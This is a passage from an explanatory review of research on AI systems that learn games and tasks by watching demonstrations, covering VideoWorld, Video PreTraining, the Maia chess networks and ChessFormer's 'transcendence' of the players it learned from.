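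VideoWorld clearly plays worse than its demonstrator, KataGo, which supplied the moves in its videos. Ren and colleagues call KataGo arguably the strongest Go program available, and even the version set to 9-dan finished 383 points ahead of VideoWorld. They did not test whether VideoWorld could beat the people whose positions it saw. Even if it could, it would not have surpassed the players it copied, because it copied KataGo's moves rather than theirs.

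### From diagrams to real video

The same group moved on to filmed tasks in *VideoWorld 2* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They collected about seven hours of tutorials on folding paper and building with blocks, and had each model generate a video starting from a picture of an unfamiliar table. A separate classifier then checked the video for each step of the task. The original VideoWorld got the first of seven paper-folding steps right in 70.3% of attempts but never completed all seven. When it also learned its codes from robot videos, it completed all seven in 31.9% of attempts.

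Its codes had captured lighting, background and camera movement along with the actions. *VideoWorld 2* uses a video generator that can already produce realistic pictures to handle appearance, so the codes can mainly represent movement. This raised the completion rate to 68.8% without the robot videos and 72.3% with them. In all these tests, the model generated a video of the paper-folding task rather than controlling a robot to do it.

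Go diagrams largely avoid the problem of appearance, because almost nothing changes between frames except the stones. A camera over a real Go board would also record hands, shadows and small shifts in the view. Learning from such footage would be closer to what Capablanca described, but the Go results don't show that VideoWorld could do it.

*PhiZero* (2026) places both VideoWorld projects within a wider effort to learn from unlabelled video. Much of that work tries to infer the actions that cause changes between frames, while the VideoWorld projects study whether a network can learn to plan directly from videos of a task. PhiZero learns a compact, task-independent "physical language" for changes in the world.

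### Working out the actions first

VideoWorld uses its inverse dynamics model after the video network has chosen a move. An older approach uses one before training, to add the missing actions to the videos. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) did this for the video game Minecraft, adding the players' key presses and mouse movements.

The OpenAI team paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings held back from training. The team then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of web video and trained a policy on those labels by behavioural cloning.

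Inferring an action that has already happened is easier than choosing one, because the model can use the frames that follow it. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player probably pressed the key that opens it. A policy must predict the key press before the menu appears, which requires some idea of what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model used labelled data about a hundred times more efficiently than behavioural cloning. In an earlier method, the learner collected its own labelled examples by playing, but it could get stuck if it never tried the actions it needed to recognise.

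After training on the web videos, the policy could cut down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The contractors weren't the players in the web videos, so this is only an indirect comparison with the demonstrators. The team then continued the policy's training with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. After that, the policy could make diamond tools, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

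### Combining observation with a reward

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses a reward from the start. The learner receives pairs of successive positions from the demonstrators' games, without the actions. It also plays the game itself and receives the score, which measures how well its own choices are working.

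The method builds on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in position s. Each training step reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's estimate of later rewards.

To fill in a missing action, the learner compares the demonstrator's change of position with changes from its own play. It assigns the action that produced the closest match and replaces it whenever it finds a closer one. During play, it also looks for demonstrator positions similar to its current position and picks one of the closest at random. It then learns from both its own action and the demonstrator's:

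loss = Φ · L(demonstrator) + (1 − Φ) · L(learner)

The weight Φ determines how much the demonstrator counts:

Φ = min(ΔQ · w, ε)

All three quantities on the right lie between 0 and 1. ΔQ is high when the network estimates that the demonstrator's action is better than the learner's. The value of w rises as the network trains more on similar positions, since its early estimates are unreliable. The value of ε is high when the learner has found a close match for the demonstrator's change of position. If ΔQ is 0.8, w is 0.5 and ε is 0.9, then Φ is 0.4, and the demonstrator's action gets 40% of the weight in the loss. If the match is poor and ε is 0.2, that share falls to 20%.

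Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games on a 10×10 grid. In Space Invaders, where the demonstrators scored 95, the learner's average final score depended on how many changes of position it received:

| Demonstrator data | Learner's score | Lead over demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 changes | 115 | 21% |
| 30,000 changes | 170 | 79% |
| 100,000 changes | 186 | 96% |

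In that game, the weight on the demonstrators rose during the first 1.5 million steps of training, stayed high for another million, and fell almost to zero by the end of training at five million steps. The learner used the demonstrators to get started and then relied on its own experience.

The new method's lead over these demonstrators is less surprising than it sounds, because they were DQN agents that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis had deliberately stopped training early. Ordinary DQN could have passed them with more practice. A comparison with ordinary DQN over the same five million steps is a better measure of the value of watching. The new method scored between 24% and 130% higher than DQN in four of the five games, and about the same in Freeway, where DQN learned to play well without help. Three earlier methods that also learned from positions alone failed to pass the demonstrators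 in the games tested, but they did not learn from the game's score.

Applying this method to Go or chess would require a good way to judge which positions are similar. Even in Space Invaders, a difference of one pixel can matter. Accepting looser matches there reduced the final score from 186 to 126. In Go, two positions that differ by a single stone may require completely different moves.

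## Copying human players at their own level: Maia

The VideoWorld team replaced the human players' moves with KataGo's. Maia, a series of chess networks, is instead meant to predict the move that a person of a given rating will play, including mistakes (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). A program that does this well could serve as a realistic practice opponent or show students the errors typical of their level.

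The usual measure of success is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played.

### Nine networks for nine levels

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into nine bands, each 100 rating points wide, from 1100 to 1999. They kept only games in which both players were in the same band, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. That is enough games for Leela, an open-source engine that learns from self-play, to go from random moves to superhuman strength. Maia uses the same kind of network, trained to predict human moves instead of winning ones.

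The Maia researchers tested each network on about 500,000 positions from each rating band. They left out bullet games, in which each player has about a minute, and the first ten moves of every game (five by each side), which players often know by heart. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when people may play almost any move. They filtered the training games in a similar way.

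Before Maia, the standard way to make a human-like opponent was to weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searched. Versions of Stockfish limited in this way matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. All of them, even the weakest, matched the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100. A weakened engine loses more games, but it doesn't make the same mistakes as weak players. The best version of Leela matched 46% of human moves, while the Maia networks matched between 46% and 52.9%, depending on the network and the rating band.

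Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players rated close to those it was trained on, and its accuracy fell for players further above or below that level. By the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score 99%, yet the networks trained on 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions. Much of the difference between the two levels must therefore lie in the other 35%.

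Search made Maia's predictions worse, although engines need it to play well. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia explore even ten continuations before choosing a move, its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### One network for every level

The original Maia's nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions about how people improve. They might predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next will miss it, and players one level higher will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Its predicted chance of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

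Maia-2 sorts players into eleven rating groups and learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each group. Changing the rating of the player to move changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% for changing the opponent's rating.

Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chessformer*, drops the groups and treats rating as a continuous scale. (Chessformer is the name of its architecture, which the Leela engine also uses; the ChessFormer of the next section is a different project.) The network learns only two rating embeddings, a "weak" one for a rating of 0 and a "strong" one for a rating of 5000. For a player rated k, it receives a blend of them:

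e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one, and a player rated 2500 gets half of each. The two embeddings represent ratings of 0 and 5000, and no human is rated near either. Training adjusts both embeddings so that blends of them predict well at the ratings players have.

The blend comes from Allie, an earlier network that works like a language model and reads the game as a list of moves. Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. It searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer.

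Monroe and colleagues compared these systems on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, again without the openings and without positions reached after a player had run low on time:

| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | No | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
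| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million in all | No | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7% on the same test. Maia-2 beat the original Maia by only 0.4 points on this test, although Tang and colleagues measured a lead of almost two points on the older Maia test. One possible reason is that Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower than the blitz games in this test.

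### Why accuracy stays far below 100%

Suppose 60% of players at a given level choose one move in some position, 30% choose a second and 10% a third. The best prediction is the first move, and it will be right 60% of the time. A better network can't improve on that, because the information it would need is not in the position. Tang and colleagues point out that even one player may choose different moves when facing the same position twice.

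Some of the missing information is in the earlier moves. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%. Going back 31 positions didn't improve it further. The history helped most with low-rated players, perhaps because it reveals something about the player and their plans.

Monroe and colleagues distinguish randomness in players' choices, which no model can predict, from patterns that a better model could still learn. Weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, and accuracy on them seems to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so making the network larger helped several times more with them than with weak players.

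### Predicting one person

A network given only a player's rating must treat everyone with that rating alike. In earlier work, researchers retrained Maia on one person's games, but this helped only if the person had played about 5,000 games. That takes roughly 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many games.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* presents Maia4All, which needs 20 of a player's games to imitate them. Continuing Maia-2's training on 20 games achieves almost nothing, so the method has two steps. In the first, the researchers train Maia-2 further on a varied set of players with long records, giving each of these "prototypes" its own embedding. This makes the network more responsive to differences between individuals. In the second, a small matching network finds a prototype whose play resembles the new player's. The new player's embedding starts as a copy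 of the prototype's, and training on the 20 games adjusts only that embedding.

Accuracy on the new players rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. The paper calls this comparable to what the older method achieved with 5,000 games. In *Matilda*, a later project on predicting very strong players, Carlson (2026) puts the older gain at four to five percentage points. Maia4All may therefore recover less than half of that gain, but it uses 20 games instead of 5,000.

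Maia4All builds on Maia-2 rather than Allie partly because Allie represents skill as a blend of a weak and a strong embedding. These blends all lie on a single line, so there is no obvious way to distinguish two equally strong players when one attacks and the other defends.

### Adding the clock

The filters in the Maia data remove the positions in which people play worst. Maia-3 does not take the clock as an input, and its training data excludes all positions after a player first dropped below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) keeps the Maia-3 architecture but adds four inputs: the time control, each player's remaining time, and how quickly the last eight moves were played. Its training data includes bullet games and time scrambles.

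To isolate the effect of the clock, they trained two networks with 23 million parameters on the same data and gave one of them blank clock inputs. They tested both on about 1.5 million positions from May 2026. Clock inputs raised accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.2% overall. When the player had less than 5% of the starting time left, they raised it from 56.6% to 59.1%.

The quality of the moves shows the difference better. Dziwniel and Lu measured it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, by comparing each move with Stockfish's best. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The two networks chose their moves at a temperature of 1. In severe time trouble, the network with clock information came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, which is inside the margin of error. The network without it lost 14.9 centipawns less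 per move than people did. With plenty of time, it played slightly worse than people. Both errors arose because it had learned a single policy that averaged calm and hurried play.

Positions in time trouble also tend to be a particular kind of position, often late in the game, so the board itself could explain some of this. Dziwniel and Lu therefore held the board fixed and changed only the time inputs, using 183,426 positions in which the human really was short of time:

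| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Network without a clock | 9.5% |
| Network with the real clock replaced by a comfortable one | 9.0% |

The same network blundered less on the same boards when its input indicated that it had plenty of time. These results come from one full training run for each network, though three pairs of shorter runs gave a similar pattern for accuracy.

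Dziwniel and Lu also trained a version with 79 million parameters and compared it with Maia-3. Their version led by 4.9 percentage points in severe time trouble and by 0.4 points on blitz positions filtered the way Maia-3's were. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage in the first comparison because it never trained on positions in severe time trouble. But when Dziwniel and Lu replaced their own network's clock inputs with those from random positions, its 4.9-point lead fell by 4.3 points, so most of that lead does depend on the clock.

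*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports a larger benefit: adding time information raised the accuracy of its 15-million-parameter network by 2.4 points. The network learned from 117 million rapid games and reached 55.2% accuracy on the paper's own selection of rapid games, which can't be compared directly with Maia-3's figure. The larger benefit is surprising because players are less often short of time in rapid games, and a difference in the baseline networks may explain part of the gap.

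### How strongly the copies play

Move-matching accuracy does not measure playing strength. Tang and colleagues put Maia bots on Lichess, where people asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games against Maia-2 and 40.3% of games against the original Maia. These rates suggest that people enjoyed playing both about equally, but they are weak evidence of how good the bots were.

The centipawn results are closer to a direct answer. When a network picks moves according to its learned probabilities, those moves are on average about as good as the moves of the people it copies, as long as it has the information they had.

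The original Maia, however, always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. Suppose that 40% of players in some position find the only good move, while the rest divide equally among three different blunders. A copy that chooses moves in proportion to these probabilities will blunder 60% of the time, while one that always plays the most likely move will never blunder, because only 20% of players make each mistake. Always playing the most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players, so the copy can avoid their blunders without learning anything they didn't show it.

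The vote can also pick a bad move. If 55% of players fall into the same trap, a copy that always plays the most likely move falls into it every time. Whether choosing the most likely move makes a copy stronger therefore depends on whether people's mistakes are mostly scattered or mostly shared. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, as we would expect if people agree more on good moves.

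The comparison with engines also makes it likely that Maia plays somewhat better than the people in its training band. The strongest version of Leela matched human players in at most 46% of positions in any band, but it agreed with the network trained on 1100-rated players in 57%. Some of that difference could come from the similar design of the two networks, but Stockfish has a different design and shows the same pattern. At its deepest setting in the test, it matched about 36% of the moves of 1100-rated players and 42% of the moves of the network trained on them. Agreeing more often with an engine does not guarantee winning more games, since one blunder can outweigh many good moves.

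Another result fits this but is weaker evidence. Most of the Maia networks were best at predicting players one rating band above the band they were trained on. The moves chosen by a vote among 1100-rated players may well look like those of a 1200-rated player. But Maia also finds stronger players easier to predict, which alone could explain this result.

Always choosing the most likely move gives the best score on a test of accuracy, but it does not imitate players faithfully. In the earlier example of players who divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three moves, always predicting the first move is right 60% of the time. A program that draws its prediction at random with the same probabilities is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, of the time, even though its play is indistinguishable from the players'. A builder who wants a realistic opponent should therefore accept the lower score. Lowering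 the temperature is better for building a strong opponent, and the ChessFormer project has proved that under certain conditions this can make a copy stronger than every player in its data.

### Asking for a higher rating

Training the network with players' ratings as an input is another way to get stronger play. The network can learn from everyone's games and then, when given a rating of 2400, predict the moves a player at that level would make. Its play should be much better than that of the average player in the data, although it still copies people who were already that good.

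This works only within the range of ratings that the training data cover. Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into one group, so it produces the same move whether the requested rating is 2100 or 2800. Maia-3's formula accepts any number, and a rating of 4000 gives a blend that is 80% strong. But there are no human games at that rating to learn from, so nothing in the training makes the network play at that level.

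Maia-3's predictions become less accurate well before that. Carlson tested its 23-million-parameter version on games by accounts he had checked for bots and cheats. Accuracy was 62.9% for players rated 2700 to 2800, but 59.8% for those rated 2900 to 3000. He then took Maia-3's 16 likeliest moves in each position, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Training runs with and without Stockfish's evaluations showed that the improvement came from the evaluations rather than the extra games. The evaluations made almost no difference for players rated 2500 to 2800. Carlson concludes that the best players' moves depend on calculation that Maia-3, which does not search, fails to reproduce. His sample above 3000 contained only 105 people, but the predictions improved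 for 91% of them.

Before Carlson filtered his data, between 76% and 98% of it above a rating of 3000 came from accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. A network trained on the unfiltered games would mostly copy engines when asked to play like a 3000-rated human.

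## Beating every player in the data: ChessFormer

An AI that copies players but avoids their scattered mistakes might outplay even the best of them. To test this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess networks only on games by players rated no higher than a chosen limit. According to a blog post about the project, also titled *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently reached a rating of about 1500, and this observation prompted the work.

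The games came from Lichess, which had about a billion from January to October 2023 before the team applied the rating limits. The three networks, ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, are named after their limits. Each has 50 million parameters and, like Chess-GPT, reads PGN one character at a time. None received the rules, the board or the players' ratings. A game's text includes its result, but only after the last move, so the result can't help the network predict the moves.

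Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. It could write any characters, and it lost the game if it made no legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the games at temperatures from 0.001, where the network nearly always makes its most likely choice, to 1.5, where it chooses more randomly than it learned to from its training data.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Even at 1450, ChessFormer 1000 was 450 points above the strongest players it had learned from, and by the Elo formula it should score about 93% against them. ChessFormer 1300 was about 200 points above its strongest demonstrators, which gives an expected score of 76%. ChessFormer 1500 played at about the level of its demonstrators. ChessFormer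 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 surpassed their demonstrators only at low temperatures.

### A definition and a limit

Zhang and colleagues call this result transcendence and define it precisely. Suppose there are k demonstrators with policies f₁ to f_k. Every possible move in every position earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after it. R(f) is the average reward of the moves that policy f makes over a set of test positions, and f̂ is the policy the learner ends up with. Transcendence means that

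R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k))

A learner that beats the average demonstrator but not the best one does not qualify.

They then prove that a perfect copy playing at a temperature of 1 never qualifies. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and that every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the moves in every position. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the learner's policy is the average of the demonstrators' policies, so

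R(f̂) = R((f₁ + … + f_k)/k) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k))/k

≤ max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k))

The first line holds because the average reward depends linearly on the probabilities. If one player finds the winning move 80% of the time and another finds it 40% of the time, a model that copies both equally finds it 60% of the time. The second line holds because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

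This proof concerns single moves, but a similar argument applies to whole games. A network that perfectly copied the game records would produce each sequence of moves as often as the group does. It would do as well as a demonstrator picked at random before each game, so its results would match the group's average. To do better than its best demonstrator, the network has to play differently from the group.

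### What lowering the temperature does

Temperature changes the probabilities of the moves according to a simple formula. If the network has learned a probability p for a move, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

p^(1/τ) / (sum of the same power for every move)

In the earlier Maia example, the only good move had a probability of 40% and three blunders had 20% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the network squares each probability, giving 0.16 for the good move and 0.04 for each blunder. These add up to 0.28, so the good move's share rises to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. At 0.25, the network raises each probability to the fourth power, and the share rises to 84%.

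Now suppose that 40% of players still find the good move, but the other 60% all make the same blunder. The demonstrators play equally well in both cases, yet lowering the temperature has opposite effects:

| Temperature | Good move, with three blunders at 20% each | Good move, with one blunder at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

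(The formula in Zhang and colleagues' proofs is slightly different and gives other values at intermediate temperatures, but it leads to the same choice as the temperature approaches zero.)

A mistake that one player makes habitually can still be less common than the good move across the group. Suppose two players each find the good move 40% of the time, but one otherwise blunders with the queen and the other with a rook. A low-temperature copy of either player alone would always blunder. A copy of both learns probabilities of 40% for the good move and 30% for each blunder, so at a low temperature it always plays the good move.

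Whether transcendence is possible at low temperatures therefore depends on how good the most popular moves are. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always playing the most likely move.

The paper applies this result to two simplified cases. In the first, a single demonstrator plays perfectly except for some share of moves chosen at random. The best move is still the most likely one in every position, so the low-temperature copy plays perfectly. In the second, there are several specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in one type of position and randomly in all others. Suppose there are ten specialists, ten equally common types of position, and 30 legal moves with a single best one. Each specialist finds the best move only 13% of the time overall. In the combined data, the best move also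 has a probability of 13%, but every other move has only 3%. A low-temperature copy would therefore find the best move every time.

A small simulation showed the same pattern. Five artificial demonstrators each sorted points into ten classes using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

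These results assume that many demonstrators have faced the same position, but after about move 15 of a chess game, nearly every position in the data is unique and has only one recorded move. The network has to generalise from similar positions, so the "vote" includes players who never saw the position. As evidence that ChessFormer can do this, Zhang and colleagues plotted its internal activations and found that the network represents decided positions differently from opening ones and groups similar openings together. The plot makes such generalisation plausible, but it doesn't show that the network pools the right moves.

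ChessFormer also votes on one character at a time rather than on complete moves. In PGN, a knight move begins with N and a queen move with Q. Suppose the network gives 35% to one queen move, 25% and 20% to two knight moves, and 20% to a pawn move. At a temperature near zero, it writes N first, because the knight moves total 45%, and then plays the 25% knight move, even though the queen move was the most popular. The proofs don't cover voting by character, but the results suggest it did little harm.

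### Where the extra strength comes from

To find out how a lower temperature improves play, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played against the lowest level of Stockfish at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they drew 100 moves from the same network in the same position at a temperature of 1. They then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and to rank the moves available:

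| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The gain of about two percentage points is an average per move, and the network made about 38 moves per game. The gain was uneven, exceeding five points in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that large improvements in a few positions account for most of the extra strength.

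In one of their examples of such positions, Black must move a rook to a particular square or lose a lot of material. In another, the queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but the opponent would take the queen on the next move. As the temperature falls, the network settles on the safe move in both. Weak players sometimes miss a threat like this, but they don't all miss the same one. In the blog post, Zhang and Malach compare the network to a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium full of players rated 1000 shouts loudest.

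The Maia team had given a similar explanation for their own networks. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote that playing the version trained on 1100-rated players was like playing a committee of those players, but that it still made many human-like blunders. When a person made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Some blunders are common enough to get a substantial share of the vote, so a lower temperature won't remove all of them.

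Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models scored higher on a reading-comprehension test at lower temperatures. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this result supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors but is not an example of transcendence.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 fell short

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its data was not diverse enough. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that such mistakes alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, a vote among players rated 1500 would remove fewer random mistakes than a vote among players rated 1000.

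They tested this by measuring how much players disagreed in the same position. Their measure is the entropy of the moves, divided by its largest possible value:

diversity = −Σ p · log₂ p / log₂ n

p is the share of players who chose a move, the sum covers every move they chose, and n is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose every legal move equally often. With 32 legal moves, the earlier position with three scattered blunders scores 0.38, and the one with a single shared blunder scores 0.19.

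The team took a million games from each collection and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per collection. Average diversity fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, which is what their explanation predicts.

However, the measure covers only openings, the start of the middlegame and some endgames, because later middlegame positions almost never recur. It also counts disagreement over good moves, so a position where players divide equally among three equally good moves scores 0.32 even though there are no mistakes to remove. Stronger players would probably agree more often in any case, so the ordering of three collections is weak evidence that diversity caused the failure.

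Another possible explanation is that a network of this kind can't play much better than a 1500 rating, whoever it learns from. All three ChessFormers reached roughly the same rating, although their demonstrators differed by up to 500 points. Chess-GPT, whose larger version is the same size, also seemed weaker than the average player it learned from. A network that keeps track of the board imperfectly makes mistakes that no demonstrator made. Voting removes the demonstrators' scattered mistakes, but the network outplays them only if that improvement outweighs the mistakes it adds, which is easier when the demonstrators are weak.

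Maia's ratings show a similar pattern, even though its networks receive the board. On Lichess, the bot trained on 1100-rated players has had a rating of 1582 in slow games, far above its demonstrators. The bot trained on 1900-rated players has had a blitz rating of 1686, well below its demonstrators. The gap between the two bots' ratings has little meaning because they come from different speeds of play, but the second bot's shortfall of more than 200 points is harder to dismiss. It also conflicts with the Maia team's statement, when they introduced the bots, that every version played above its training range. The lack of search, which Carlson blamed for Maia-3's weaker predictions of the very best players, may be part of the reason.

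Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate these explanations. If it passed a rating of 1500, the limit would have been the size of the network. If it played no better than ChessFormer 1500, a lack of scattered mistakes in the data would become a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained only networks of 50 million parameters, so their result doesn't settle the question.

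### How reliable the ratings are

ChessFormer never played against people, including those it learned from, so Zhang and colleagues rated it indirectly. They first played three levels of Stockfish against three of the Maia bots, which had Lichess ratings. This gave the Stockfish levels Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of about 45 to 60 points. They then used Stockfish to rate ChessFormer.

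Each step could add an error. The first depends on how bots get their ratings on Lichess. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a critique of another chess network, points out that the site's normal matchmaking does not pair people with bots. People must seek out a bot and challenge it, so its opponents may not be typical of players with their ratings. The later steps compare programs only with other programs, and those results may not match results against people.

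The network's rating also depends mainly on 100 of the 300 games, those against the weakest of the three versions of Stockfish. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 36% against that version, but only 10% against the middle one and 2% against the strongest.

The rule on illegal moves probably made the low-temperature results slightly worse. A network that writes an illegal move at a temperature of 1 may well write a legal one on the next attempt, but at 0.001 it will almost certainly write the same illegal move five times and lose.

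The best player in the data may be stronger than the rating limit implies, because some people rated below 1000 are improving quickly or have not played enough games for their rating to settle. That could reduce ChessFormer 1000's lead, but it is unlikely to remove all 450 points. ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points is less secure, and ChessFormer 1500 could be somewhat stronger or weaker than the best player in its data.

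### Other ways to outperform every source

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to beat every demonstrator: skill denoising (removing scattered mistakes), skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three with language models that learned facts about a fictional world.

The researchers took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an open database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that the models could not already know the answers. They then created artificial sources and gave each one a mix of true and false claims. The models trained on short paragraphs generated from these claims, with sentences in the form "The employer of A is B". To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence and checked whether it filled in the rest correctly.

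In the denoising experiment, every source was equally reliable on every topic and made errors independently. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to 20%, as the proof about perfect copies predicts. Always choosing the most likely answer worked because the sources' errors were spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was the most common one.

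Skill selection relies on people contributing more where they know more. The proof that a copy can't beat its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1 assumes that everyone supplies an equal share of the moves in every position. Suppose one player is right 90% of the time in endgames and 50% in middlegames, while another has the opposite strengths. If test positions are half endgames and half middlegames, each player is right 70% of the time. But if each supplies 80% of the moves in their stronger phase, the copy is right 82% of the time in both phases (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), so it beats both players even at a temperature of 1.

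For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires

average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0

where r_a and r_b are the sources' rewards on a question, and g_a and g_b are their shares of the data on it. In other words, the source that is better on a question must also tend to supply more of the data. In their experiment, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but mostly wrote about its own topics. With enough sources, the models reached almost perfect accuracy. Selection can work even when most people share the same misconception, provided that those who know better supply most of the answers. Something like this may happen in chess, because players who have studied an opening probably reach its positions more often than others do.

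In skill generalization, no single source has the answer, so the model has to combine facts from several. For example, to name the city where a person works, the model might need the person's employer from one source and the employer's location from another. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that some source could answer alone. On questions that no source could answer alone, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the single facts more raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time. The researchers regard this as selection rather than generalization, because the model then only had to recall two facts in turn, each available from some source.

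Denoising alone probably doesn't explain how ChessFormer beat every player in its data. Under Abreu and colleagues' definition, denoising requires test questions of a kind that all the sources answered in training. Chess openings meet that requirement, but most of ChessFormer's middlegame positions had never occurred before, so it must also have generalised in some way.

### Learning from players who slip

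The proofs about low temperatures assume unlimited data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, examine how many games a learner needs if it wants to play as well as a demonstrator would without mistakes. They model the demonstrator's policy as

π_η = (1 − η) · π* + η · ν

Here π* is the policy the demonstrator would follow without slips, ν is the policy that produces the slips, and η is the share of moves that come from ν.

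If the learner has only recordings, the number of games it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the fraction of moves that are slips and H is the number of moves in a game. In a 40-move game, slips on 1% of moves increase the number of games needed by about half, slips on 10% multiply it by more than 80, and slips on 20% multiply it by almost 12,000. This is a worst case, but it can occur even when the learner knows how often the slips happen and what they look like. The number grows so quickly because long games without a slip are rare. A player who slips on one move in ten completes 40 moves without a slip in only 1.5% of games, so the recordings may hardly ever show the positions that perfect play leads to.

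This is consistent with the ChessFormer results, because Zhang and colleagues' networks only had to play better than weak, error-prone players, while Sriraman and colleagues require the learner to match a player who makes no errors. Chess is also easier than the worst case, because players keep choosing sensible moves after a mistake, and the learner can learn from those moves.

The learner needs far fewer games if it can ask the demonstrator what to play in positions from its own games, as in DAgger. The demonstrator's answers still contain slips, but a slip no longer changes the course of the recorded game. The number of games needed grows at most with the square of the game's length. It need not grow with length at all if the demonstrator, apart from its slips, always plays the same move in a given position, and the slips are neither too frequent nor concentrated on one wrong move.

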